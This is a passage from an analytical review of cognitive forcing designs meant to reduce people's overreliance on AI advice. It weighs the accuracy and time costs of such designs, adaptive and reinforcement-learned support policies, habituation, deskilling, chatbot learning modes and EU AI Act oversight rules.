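| 40% | 7.6 | 3.0 | +4.6 |
| 25% | 4.8 | 3.8 | +1.0 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 4.5 | −2.6 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 4.8 | −3.8 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 5.0 | −4.8 |

The 21% break-even rate is very uncertain. Rounding in the published overall averages alone could put it anywhere from 16% to 25%. Chance matters more, because the published standard errors suggest that the true effect of forcing when the AI was right could plausibly be anything from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 12. With a 12-point loss, forcing would break even only at an error rate of 39%, while with no loss it would help at any error rate. If success means getting the full decision right, including the best substitute, the break-even rate is 44%, so by that measure forcing slightly reduced accuracy in the experiment.

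The same formula gives a break-even error rate of 33% for the veterinary radiologists who judged first, but their AI was wrong on only about 6% of findings.

*G* and *L* probably would not stay fixed as AI systems improved. People who rarely see an AI make a mistake may become less inclined to reject its good advice, which would make forcing less harmful. They may also become worse at noticing the remaining mistakes, even with a forcing step, which would make it less useful. But unless *L* falls a lot, a step that interrupts every decision gets harder to justify as errors become rarer.

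### Fifty minutes for four mistakes

Cognitive forcing affects time as well as accuracy. If each of 100 decisions starts with a 30-second wait, the user waits for 50 minutes in total. At the error rate in the 2021 experiment, the AI's advice would be wrong in 25 of those decisions. Overreliance on the ingredient fell from 64% to 48%, so the user would accept wrong advice 12 times instead of 16. That is 12.5 minutes of waiting for each mistake avoided. At the roughly $10 an hour that participants earned, avoiding each mistake costs about $2, which is a lot if the mistake concerns a plate of rice but very little if it is a missed brain haemorrhage. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, each avoided mistake would take more than an hour of waiting.

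This sum probably overstates the time lost, since a user who thinks during the wait may decide faster afterwards. Still, the whole 2021 session averaged 15 minutes for 26 questions, or less than 35 seconds each including the questionnaires, so a 30-second wait is long for this task. The drop in overreliance is an average across all three forcing designs, and the other two have no fixed wait. If asking for a first answer gives the same benefit, a designer has little reason to make people watch a false progress message.

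Supporters of forcing can reply that some mistakes do more harm than others. If a wrong choice after wrong advice does ten times as much harm as one after right advice, the break-even rate falls from 21% to about 3%, because each point gained after wrong advice counts ten times as much. But a doctor who rejects an AI's correct warning of a haemorrhage does just as much harm as one who accepts a false all-clear. Unequal harm favours forcing only if the AI's mistakes tend to be more dangerous than the ones people make when they overrule it, and this will vary from system to system.

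People may also learn from the extra effort and make better decisions later, a benefit that a count of their current mistakes leaves out. The physics students learned more by trying problems first, but they then saw a correct solution. An AI's user may see a wrong one and have no way of knowing. In the experiments with fictitious tissue samples, people who worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it. Any benefit from learning therefore depends on people finding out which answers were right, and a forcing step alone doesn't provide that feedback.

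## Tailoring forcing to the person and the case

A forcing step takes time on every decision but improves only some, so designers could reserve it for the people or cases that need it. To identify those people, researchers have mostly looked at need for cognition. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues gave people logic puzzles and looked at who overrelied on the AI, in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) and *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (2025). *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment in which de Jong's team combined forcing with partial explanations.

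| Study | Finding on need for cognition |
|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues (2021) | More benefits of forcing reached significance in the high half, without a test of the difference |
| De Jong's team (2025) | Similar to 2021, according to de Jong |
| Shaw and Nave | High scorers had lower odds of adopting a wrong answer |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | No clear pattern on hard mazes; on medium ones, the drawn route made less difference to high scorers |
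| Ghosh and colleagues | No significant effect on accuracy or on how much the prompts helped |
| Vejandla and colleagues | Forcing failed to reduce bias, especially among low scorers |
| Swaroop and colleagues (2023) | Overreliers scored lower, but not significantly (p = .10 without time pressure) |
| Swaroop and colleagues (2025) | Overreliers scored lower in one experiment (p = .038), but not significantly in the other (p = .13) |
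| Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) | Low scorers opened on-demand advice less often |

Several studies suggest that people who enjoy thinking overrely less, but the link is weak, and in the 2021 study, the higher-scoring half followed wrong suggestions more often. The case for tailoring depends on whether forcing helps these people more. Ghosh and colleagues tested that directly and found no significant difference. Even if the 2021 pattern were real, a system that forced only high scorers would leave everyone else as exposed to wrong advice as before.

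### Confidence, expertise and the tendency to overrely

Other traits haven't predicted overreliance much better. In the first 2025 experiment, overreliers scored lower on openness to experience. In the second, they scored lower on neuroticism and higher on agreeableness, but not lower on openness. The most promising trait is actively open-minded thinking, which Swaroop and colleagues measured only in the second experiment, where overreliers scored clearly lower (p < .001). The size of these links is hard to judge. For need for cognition, the 2025 paper gives a correlation of −0.41 among 147 people with p = .038, but a correlation that strong in a sample that size would have a p-value far below .001, so the −0.41 is probably some other statistic, such as a regression coefficient.

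Confidence seems to vary with the case as much as with the person. In the 2025 experiment that de Jong summarizes, people engaged with forcing when they felt able to work through the problem themselves, and relied on the AI when they didn't. That fits the cost-benefit account, since people have little reason to think hard about a problem they don't expect to solve.

A person's expertise could justify either more forcing or less. De Jong suggests that novices may benefit when a system withholds its advice, because they practise their own reasoning, while experts who can judge the advice directly may find this tedious. But novices are also the least able to catch a mistake, even when a design makes them think. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram study were right on only a fifth of the images where the AI was wrong. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen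 and colleagues (2025) present Modiste, a tool that learns from each person's decisions which support to offer, such as a language model's prediction or the consensus of experts, so designers don't have to settle this in advance. They used simulations to identify the expertise profiles for which a personal policy works better than a shared one.

A more direct approach is to look at how often someone has already overrelied. In the puzzles that Swaroop and colleagues used, people chose one of five medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules to the symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Accepting a second-best or wrong recommendation counted as overreliance. The people who overrelied most in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half as well. By a rough calculation from the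 published test statistics, about 70% of people stayed in the same half of the overreliance ranking, compared with 50% expected by chance, so sorting people by their early overreliance would misplace about 30% of them.

Time pressure also matters. In a study by Swaroop and colleagues, judging before seeing the advice reduced overreliance significantly only when countdown timers were on the screen. With timers, overreliance was 44% when people judged first and 59% when they saw the advice at once, compared with 36% and 41% without timers. Judging first added 14 seconds per puzzle without clearly improving overall accuracy. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, overreliers were right 70% of the time when they judged first and 55% when they saw the advice at once, but these figures probably come from only about two dozen people.

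Trust can change within a session too. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) studied lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, and found that trust at the start of an interaction strongly predicted whether people would rely on the AI. They propose basing forced pauses on the user's current trust, and report that this reduces overreliance.

### Learning from past decisions when to help

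Because so many factors could matter, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose which support to give. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which action earns the most reward in each situation. Their program learned offline, from records of earlier decisions, so nobody had to receive help from a half-trained program, and the researchers could inspect the result before using it.

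Before each question about a fictional client's exercises, the program looked up the current state, which had five parts:

- the person's need for cognition, high or low
- their knowledge at the outset, from three questions answered without help
- whether they had been right on at least 60% of earlier questions of this type
- the type of question, meaning whether intensity, the client's goal, safety or a medical condition decided the answer
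- whether the AI was right

Four parts of the state have two possible values each and the question type has four, which makes 64 states. The program then chose one of four actions: no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation and explanation shown only on request. Only the last is a forcing design in the 2021 sense.

The reward for each decision was

*r* = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*d*,

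where *p* is 1 if the answer was right and *d* is 1 if the person later answered a test question of the same type correctly without help. Setting λ to 0 rewards accuracy alone, and setting it to 1 rewards learning alone.

To collect the records, the researchers gave 142 people a more or less random mix of support over 24 questions each. The program then went through the records 200 times, updating its estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward action *a* brings in state *s*:

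*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

The bracket is the gap between the recorded result and the program's estimate, and α sets how far the estimate moves to close it. The term with γ adds the value of the best action in the next state, *s*′, so that an action's value includes what it makes possible later. The finished policy picks the action with the highest *Q* in each state.

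The researchers set γ to 0.99 for learning and to 0 for accuracy, which removes future rewards from the accuracy formula. *Q* then just tracks how often people succeeded with each kind of support, so the accuracy policy is close to a table of what had worked best in each of the 64 states. The table is based on only about 3,400 decisions, an average of 13 for each of the 256 combinations of state and action, so a typical success rate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

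The accuracy policy mostly showed the AI's reasoning, usually with a recommendation, when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the policy gave no help to people with a high need for cognition, and gave the others either no help or on-demand advice, which they seldom opened. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that the policy worked by making reliance on wrong advice unlikely, without getting people to think harder.

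They also tested whether need for cognition had shaped the policies by randomly shuffling people's scores 1,000 times and relearning the policies each time. For the learning policy, real scores produced a bigger difference between the high and low groups than shuffled scores did (p = .002). The difference was not clearly bigger for the accuracy policy (p = .10), so there is little sign that the trait was worth measuring for accuracy.

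### What the adaptive policies achieved

In the first test, 316 people were assigned to the accuracy policy, the learning policy or simple explainable AI. The AI was wrong on six of the 21 questions that came with help. The second test had 964 people and added three comparison groups, which got explanations alone, a random mix of support, or a policy that rewarded accuracy and learning equally. The AI was wrong on four of 15 questions in that test.

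The accuracy policy beat simple explainable AI in both tests, whether people had a high or low need for cognition. In the second test, it also beat explanations alone and the random mix. In each test, one group did better than the AI by itself, which is rare in this field. In the first test, people with a high need for cognition scored 75%, compared with 71% for the AI. In the second, people with a low need for cognition scored 77%, compared with 73% for the AI.

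However, the program had information that no real system has, because the researchers set the last part of the state, which they call the AI's uncertainty, according to whether the AI was right. They describe this simplification as unrealistic. The news article from Harvard SEAS, the engineering school where the team did the research, leaves it out and describes the system as taking account of how confident the AI is. A program with this information can prevent overreliance by hiding the advice when the AI is wrong. Given that advantage, 75% is modest, since people in that group were right 59% of the time alone and would have scored about 88% if they had accepted every correct recommendation and worked alone on the rest.

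The tests also lacked the most informative comparison, a fixed rule that shows everyone the advice when the AI is right and hides it when the AI is wrong. Without it, nobody can tell whether tailoring to the person added any benefit.

Adaptation did not improve learning over simple explainable AI in either test. In the first, people with a low need for cognition learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy (p = .02), but no more than with simple explainable AI. In the second, the learning policy had no significant advantage over any other. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, the learning policy did slightly worse, if anything, than a random mix of support among people with a high need for cognition (d = −0.29, interval −0.58 to 0.006). The researchers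 blame the lack of interface designs known to help people learn, and note that the second test gave people fewer questions to learn from.

In the first test, people trusted the adaptive policy that suited their group more than they trusted simple explainable AI, but the difference in how much they enjoyed the task was not significant. In the second test, people with a high need for cognition felt they had learned more with the accuracy policy than with simple explainable AI, but their test scores did not differ significantly.

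### Identifying the people who overrely

In 2025, Swaroop and colleagues tried a simpler kind of tailoring, based only on whether somebody overrelies. To identify overreliers quickly, they included "probe questions" on which the AI deliberately gave wrong advice. Easy probes worked better than hard ones, because most people are tempted to accept the AI's answer to a hard puzzle. Using two easy probes in the judgement-first format, which people reached in about six minutes, the researchers could tell overreliers from others with 92% accuracy. Adding response times and personality scores did not improve the accuracy.

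The 92% figure probably overstates how well the method works. It measures the method's agreement with people's overreliance across the first half of the session, which seems to include their answers to the probes. It may also come from only about 37 people, the quarter of the sample who got that type of probe. How well two probes predict behaviour an hour later or on another day is unknown.

In the main experiment, 526 people each answered two probes and then got one of four policies. With the personalized policy, overreliers saw advice at once unless it was plainly wrong, in which case they saw none. The others nearly always saw advice at once, right or wrong, but had to make their own judgment first on easy puzzles where the AI was certain. The table shows people's accuracy minus the AI's, in percentage points.

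| Policy | Overreliers | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| Swapped (each group gets the other's policy) | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Advice always shown at once | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random mix | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Overreliers did significantly better with the personalized policy than with any other. But overall, the policy did no better than always showing the advice immediately, because the other group scored lower with it, though not significantly.

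The policy that helped overreliers hid wrong advice and used no forcing. This again required knowing when the AI was wrong. The policy also worked for the other group. When they got it in the swapped condition, they scored +8 and finished each puzzle 11 seconds faster than with the policy designed for them. The two groups' combined results suggest that hiding wrong advice from everybody would have averaged about +6, compared with +4 for the personalized policy. That gap could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to sort people into groups before choosing a policy.

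The sorting may have backfired. Among people the probes had classed as careful, those then given the personalized policy accepted plainly wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 18% for those given a random mix. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people settle early on a strategy for using the AI, and that those who saw a varied mix for longer learned to verify its answers. If so, overreliance depends partly on the support people get, and a system that relaxes its checks on careful users could make them less careful.

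### Forcing only the doubtful cases

The alternative is to select cases instead of people, and force a decision only when the AI seems unsure. Unlike the policies in those experiments, a trigger used in practice has to rely on information available at the time, such as the model's estimate of its confidence.

Suppose an AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 decisions, and a trigger applies forcing to the 200 that look most doubtful. Suppose also that forcing has the average effects from 2021, adding 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and subtracting 5 when it is right. The result depends on how many of the AI's 100 mistakes are among those 200 decisions.

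| AI mistakes among the forced cases | Right choices gained | Right choices lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (trigger no better than chance) | 3.8 | 9.0 | −5.2 |
| 42 | 8.0 | 7.9 | about 0 |
| 60 | 11.4 | 7.0 | +4.4 |
| 80 | 15.2 | 6.0 | +9.2 |
| 100 | 19.0 | 5.0 | +14.0 |
| 100 (all 1,000 decisions forced) | 19.0 | 45.0 | −26.0 |

To keep four-fifths of the benefit, the trigger has to catch 80 of the 100 mistakes while interrupting only 120 of the 900 correct suggestions. The break-even rule for forcing every decision now applies only to the forced cases, so at least 21% of them must be AI mistakes. A trigger that meets this threshold can make forcing worthwhile even when the AI is too accurate to justify forcing every decision. If the forcing step is a 30-second wait, forcing only these 200 cases also cuts the total waiting time from more than eight hours to 100 minutes.

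The calculation assumes, perhaps optimistically, that people catch mistakes on doubtful cases as well as they did in the 2021 study. The missed food in the meal task was visible, but a real system's uncertainty often comes from a blurred photograph or ambiguous symptoms, and then the person may not know the answer either.

Forcing only some cases may also change how people treat the rest. Without time pressure, participants in the 2023 puzzle study overrelied more on immediate advice when they saw it on only some puzzles than on all of them. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect. A selective trigger could have a related effect if users learn that no interruption means the AI is confident. They would then accept more of the advice in uninterrupted cases, both wrong and right, so accuracy could rise or fall.

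### Confident mistakes

A trigger based on uncertainty can't catch mistakes the AI makes confidently. If 40 of the 100 mistakes in the example are of this kind, even an otherwise perfect trigger gains only 4.4 right choices, and those 40 mistakes reach users unchecked. Consistent bias is a likely source of such mistakes. If a model has learned to recommend calling the police more often for Muslim men, there is no reason to expect its uncertainty to be high when it does so.

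One reply is to also use forcing on a small random sample of cases where the AI is confident. If 50 of the 200 interruptions went to these cases, they would catch only two or three of the 40 mistakes. But in a judgement-first design, where people decide before seeing the AI's advice, the sample would also show where they regularly disagree with the AI when it is confident, so that somebody can investigate.

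Designers could respond by applying forcing to more cases, but interruptions have drawbacks too. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that some research has found that forcing worsens automation bias, and also mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

### Who gets forced, and who decides

One problem with tailoring forcing to the person is that the system may misjudge how much a user overrelies on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues' answer is to keep updating the estimate as people work. But a system can count overreliance only on cases where it knows the AI was wrong, and in medicine it may take months to find out. Probe questions, which pair a case with deliberately wrong advice, avoid the wait, and airport baggage screening uses something similar to keep staff alert. But a hospital could hardly attach such advice to a real patient's scan, and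 Swaroop and colleagues point out that doctors may recognize a fake patient.

Unequal treatment is a problem even when the estimates are right. Two doctors in one department could see different advice about the same patient because one scored lower on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues warn that employers could use records of skill or motivation to discriminate, and propose that users alone decide what the system tracks. This would protect the doctor, but the people who overrely most could opt out of the tracking that would reveal their overreliance.

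De Jong objects to cognitive forcing on grounds of professional autonomy, because requiring an experienced professional to reason first implies that she wouldn't otherwise. An adaptive tool is still insulting, because it has to assess her competence, and she loses some control over her own development. De Jong asks whether the system, the organization or the professionals themselves should decide which users have to reason first.

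Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues reply that users, not managers, should set the system's goals. They add that deploying an ordinary decision aid without studying its effects on people's skills and autonomy is also a value judgement. Buçinca told Harvard SEAS that rules such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight on the assumption that people will catch the algorithm's errors, but a badly designed interface can prevent them from doing so. Professionals who are responsible for catching those errors on behalf of a patient or defendant can't reasonably claim that how they check is entirely a personal matter.

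The autonomy objection is therefore strongest against systems that rank people. Asking every doctor for a first answer when the AI's confidence is low doesn't require judging any of them. Letting people choose whether to use forcing would respect their autonomy more, but it might miss those who most need a check. In both of the 2025 experiments, overreliers reported putting less effort into the task than others, so they may be the least likely to volunteer for a design that demands more effort.

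## Repeated use and deployed systems

A hospital that adopted a forcing step would use it for years, but nearly all experiments on cognitive forcing last a single session. Over months, people might get used to the step and stop thinking when it appears. They might also keep skills they would lose if they always saw the AI's answers. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility over months of ordinary work. The closest evidence comes from studies of security warnings, students and chess players.

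### What one session can't measure

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that help people make decisions. Only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi propose splitting the effect of an algorithm at any given time into two parts:

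global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

The global effect compares people who have always had the algorithm with people who have never had it. The immediate effect is the change when someone first gets it, and the habituation effect compares long-standing users with first-time users. The "skilling effect" compares people who have just lost the algorithm with people who never had it.

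The same definitions apply to a forcing step. Suppose it lowers overreliance from 64% to 48% at first, as in the 2021 experiment, but overreliance rises to 58% after a month. The immediate effect is −16 percentage points, the habituation effect is +10 and the global effect is −6. An employer needs to know the global effect, but a single session mostly measures the immediate effect. Wang and Baiocchi recommend estimating all of these effects by giving some people the tool throughout, giving others no tool, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times.

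Overreliance can change within half an hour. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, asked 47 participants to work out people's occupations from 50 short biographies. The AI was wrong once in every block of five. The fitted trend in overreliance rose about 13 percentage points from the first block to the last. Among participants who did all 50 in one sitting, the time spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. Among those who did ten short sessions at least an hour apart, overreliance also rose for those who saw explanations and fell slightly for those who didn't, but each group had only about a dozen people. The study had no forcing step, so it can't show whether one would have slowed the rise.

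### Getting used to the interruption

Security warnings also interrupt people at the moment of decision, and researchers have followed their effects for longer. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) had students download and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks, on their own Android phones, from an app store the researchers had built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must not accept, such as selling their web-browsing data, and knew they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps that asked for those permissions.

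Among the 102 students who took part for at least seven days, rejection of risky apps fell from 87% to 64%. It fell to 55% among those whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, or about 70 in total. A radiologist who had to complete a forcing step on 50 scans a day would reach that number on the second day. The students' odds of rejecting a risky app were about twice as high after a break of at least a day, but their compliance still declined. In a companion study, 15 people viewed warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days. Their brain activity and eye movements suggested that attention faded within each session, partly recovered overnight and declined over the week.

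Habituation may not be the whole explanation. Students who installed a risky app saw nothing bad happen, so they may also have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. But that should have affected both groups equally, so it can't easily explain why the group with changing warnings ended up 21 points ahead.

These results carry over only partly to a thinking step. To obey a security warning, a user only has to notice it and decline. A judgement-first design is harder to ignore because users can't continue without answering, though their answers may become careless. Users can learn to spend a 30-second wait on something else, and clicking to see the advice can become automatic. Changing a prompt's appearance may also draw attention back to it without making anyone look harder at the scan. The effect of the judgement-first design seems likely to wear off most slowly, but that is a guess until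 someone compares the designs over several weeks.

Forcing steps show signs of losing their effect even within a single session. Some of Chen and Gero's participants padded their text to get past a chatbot's word requirement. A prompt may also lose some of its effect before a user has seen it often. *The Fog of Warnings* reports that habituation to ordinary notifications spreads to security warnings, even when people can tell the two apart, and that making the warnings look different or require a different response reduces the problem. A forcing step that looks like every other pop-up on a hospital computer would therefore probably be less effective from the start.

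Conversation doesn't necessarily keep people engaged either. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a four-week study of chatbot discussions about misinformation, passive agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% by the last week, while independent thinking stayed at about 7%. Participants used the AI's help but did not learn to detect misinformation themselves.

### Skills that people stop practising

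If forcing makes people practise, it could be worth having even when it doesn't improve the immediate decisions. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three experiments on what happens after AI help ends. Some participants worked on a series of problems with GPT-5, which gave correct answers on request, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everybody the same three problems. Each session lasted about 15 minutes.

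| Final three problems | Solved: had used AI | Solved: no AI | Skipped: had used AI | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the skipping rates in the second experiment.

The first experiment exaggerates the harm because its exclusions left more of the weaker participants in the AI group. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. Exclusions, including those for failing an attention check, removed 26% of the people working alone and only 3% of those with AI. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap between the groups shrank from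 17 points to 6.

The AI users' reduced performance may reflect missed practice rather than a loss of ability they had before. The people without AI had just practised on a series of similar problems and had seen the correct answer after each mistake. The AI users may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI, especially as their pay didn't depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and acknowledge that they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days, or build up with daily use.

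Missed practice is still a reason to consider a judgement-first design, which makes people attempt every case. But no group in these experiments had to answer before seeing the AI's solution. The nearest comparison comes from the second experiment, where people who said they mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, though, so the two groups probably differed in other ways too. The few who reported not using the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% among people who never had the option. Both of these groups worked unaided, so the first was probably more able or more determined to begin with.

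A randomized experiment in school mathematics gives better evidence that withholding answers can help. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found that practising with GPT-4 worsened students' later unaided work. A version set up to act as a tutor reduced the harm. But asking people for their own answer first may not be enough by itself, since Gajos and Mamykina's participants learned nothing from answering first.

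De Jong raises a different worry, that professionals could come to depend on prompts to reflect. A professional who questions the AI only when the software prompts her may never develop the habit of doing it on her own. If she then moves to a hospital with different software, she loses both the AI and the reminder. The skilling effect would measure this, but it is still only a hypothesis for forcing.

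### When people choose how much help to get

The on-demand design relies on users' restraint, and a randomized chess experiment suggests that this restraint can weaken over time. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes the experiment, in which Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave more than 200 chess students a 12-week training programme. All the students got automatic tips at key moments, and the only difference was that one group could also click a button for help at any time.

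The group with the button improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the other group. Players with the button asked for help about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last, although they knew they were relying on it too much. They also played 24% fewer training games, which may account for part of the difference. More motivated players lost less from having the button, but stronger players did not lose less than beginners.

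No group saw the AI's full advice all the time, so the study doesn't test the on-demand design against advice shown at once. But it suggests that having to click for advice won't deter people for long. The researchers conclude that organizations should limit users' control over when they get help. That makes sense for training, where the aim is to improve the student, but at work, a doctor who asks for help with a difficult case may be doing what her patient needs.

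People who can choose when to get help may also choose it where they learn least from it. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied 52,251 people who played against computer opponents on Lichess. After each game, players could ask a chess program far stronger than any human to grade every move. They requested this feedback after about 21% of wins but only 11% of losses. Feedback on losses was associated with better later play, and feedback on wins with worse later play. Stronger players were more likely to request feedback on their losses.

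Even the apparent benefit of studying losses disappeared when Riedl and Bogert adjusted for self-selection. They conclude that motivated players seek more feedback and would have improved without it. But the adjustment may not separate motivation from the effect of the feedback. It relies partly on whether a player had used the analysis before, which Riedl and Bogert treat as a measure of whether the player knew about the feature, and keen players probably discover it sooner. The finding about who asks for feedback, and when, is more secure.

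The chess players had committed to every move before they saw the program's evaluation, much as in a judgement-first design, and the evaluations were highly reliable. If Riedl and Bogert are right, even under these conditions people don't learn on average when they can choose whether to see the feedback.

### Learning modes in chatbots

Some chatbot companies already offer a setting that withholds answers. OpenAI introduced study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025. According to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025), it guides students through a problem by asking questions suited to their goals and level. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT* reports that Anthropic's Claude has a Learning Mode that also asks guiding questions. Both resemble the version of Chen and Gero's chatbot that only asked questions, except that users choose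 to turn them on.

OpenAI built study mode by giving its existing model written instructions, and warned at launch that this could make its behaviour inconsistent. The company planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Students could also easily bypass the mode by turning it off mid-conversation. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) reports that the team behind ChatGPT agrees that the standard version can serve as an "answer machine".

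The evidence on learning is limited. OpenAI ran a randomized study with more than 300 college students preparing for neuroscience and microeconomics exams, and called the early results encouraging while the analysis was still under way. Digital Watch's *OpenAI tracks how AI shapes student performance over time* reports that microeconomics students who used study mode scored about 15% higher than those who used traditional online resources. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* notes that only the microeconomics students gained. The comparison with online resources can't show whether withholding answers helped, because study mode differs from a web search in many other ways; the relevant comparison is with ordinary ChatGPT.

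OpenAI has since developed its own measures, arguing in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* that test scores can't show how students progress over time. Durham University is suspicious of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. OpenAI is right that one exam is weak evidence of lasting skill, but outside researchers would need to use the measures too before anyone could conclude much from them.

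There seem to be no public figures on how many students turn these modes on, or how many switch back when a deadline approaches. Some students probably want them, since Anthropic's Drew Bent told The Decoder that students often worry about shortcuts stunting their intellectual growth. But the chess students also knew the risk and still clicked. Liu and colleagues expect features such as AI that asks questions to be only "band-aids", because the temptation to hand over the work remains. They want developers to train AI systems to value people's long-term abilities as well as their immediate satisfaction.

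### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias but doesn't require a forcing step. The article applies to high-risk systems, including many used in areas such as hiring and policing. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. A company could plausibly meet the automation bias requirement with training and a clear warning.

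However, awareness may not change behavior much. The chess students knew they were over-relying on the AI, and most of Vicente and Matute's participants noticed the AI's mistakes but copied them anyway.

The Act comes closest to forcing in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law allows exceptions in policing and border control. But both people can see the AI's match before they judge it, so, unlike a judgement-first design, the rule doesn't protect them from the match's influence.

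### Speed, competition and who could require forcing

Most employers buy AI to get more work done, and a forcing step slows that work. De Jong argues that professionals with productivity targets have little room for reflection, and that an organization will struggle to justify the lost time unless it sees reflection as an investment in skill. If an employer adds a 30-second wait to every decision but keeps the same target, staff have to do the rest of their work faster to meet it.

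De Jong thinks competition makes this worse, because customers have a reason to switch if a rival sells the same AI without the extra step. The benefits of forcing are also hard to see, because nobody records the mistakes it prevents and a loss of skill might take years to show. De Jong asks whether the solution is design, employer or government policy, or some combination.

Employers are in the best position to introduce cognitive forcing first, since they choose the software and set the targets. Health services already pay for a second reader in many breast screening programmes, although using a single reader would be faster. A regulator could go further and require every supplier to include a forcing step, so that no company lost customers by adding it. The strongest argument for a legal rule is that a careful company can't solve this problem alone.

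But the evidence isn't yet good enough to require a particular design. Forcing takes users extra time, its benefit after months of use is unknown, and it can reduce accuracy when the AI is rarely wrong. A legal requirement could also keep a step in place long after users had learned to click through it. De Jong asks how much evidence would justify using these designs in professional practice, and how much would justify rejecting them. Waiting also has consequences, since staff will be using AI in the meantime.

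Regulators could instead require suppliers to measure how often users accept wrong advice, at launch and after several months, and let the suppliers choose the design. This would be difficult in fields where it takes a long time to find out the right answer. A large hospital group could start without waiting for a law, by introducing a forcing step in different departments at different times and later removing it from some of them. That would be close to the trial Wang and Baiocchi recommend and would show whether the step still worked after the first week.
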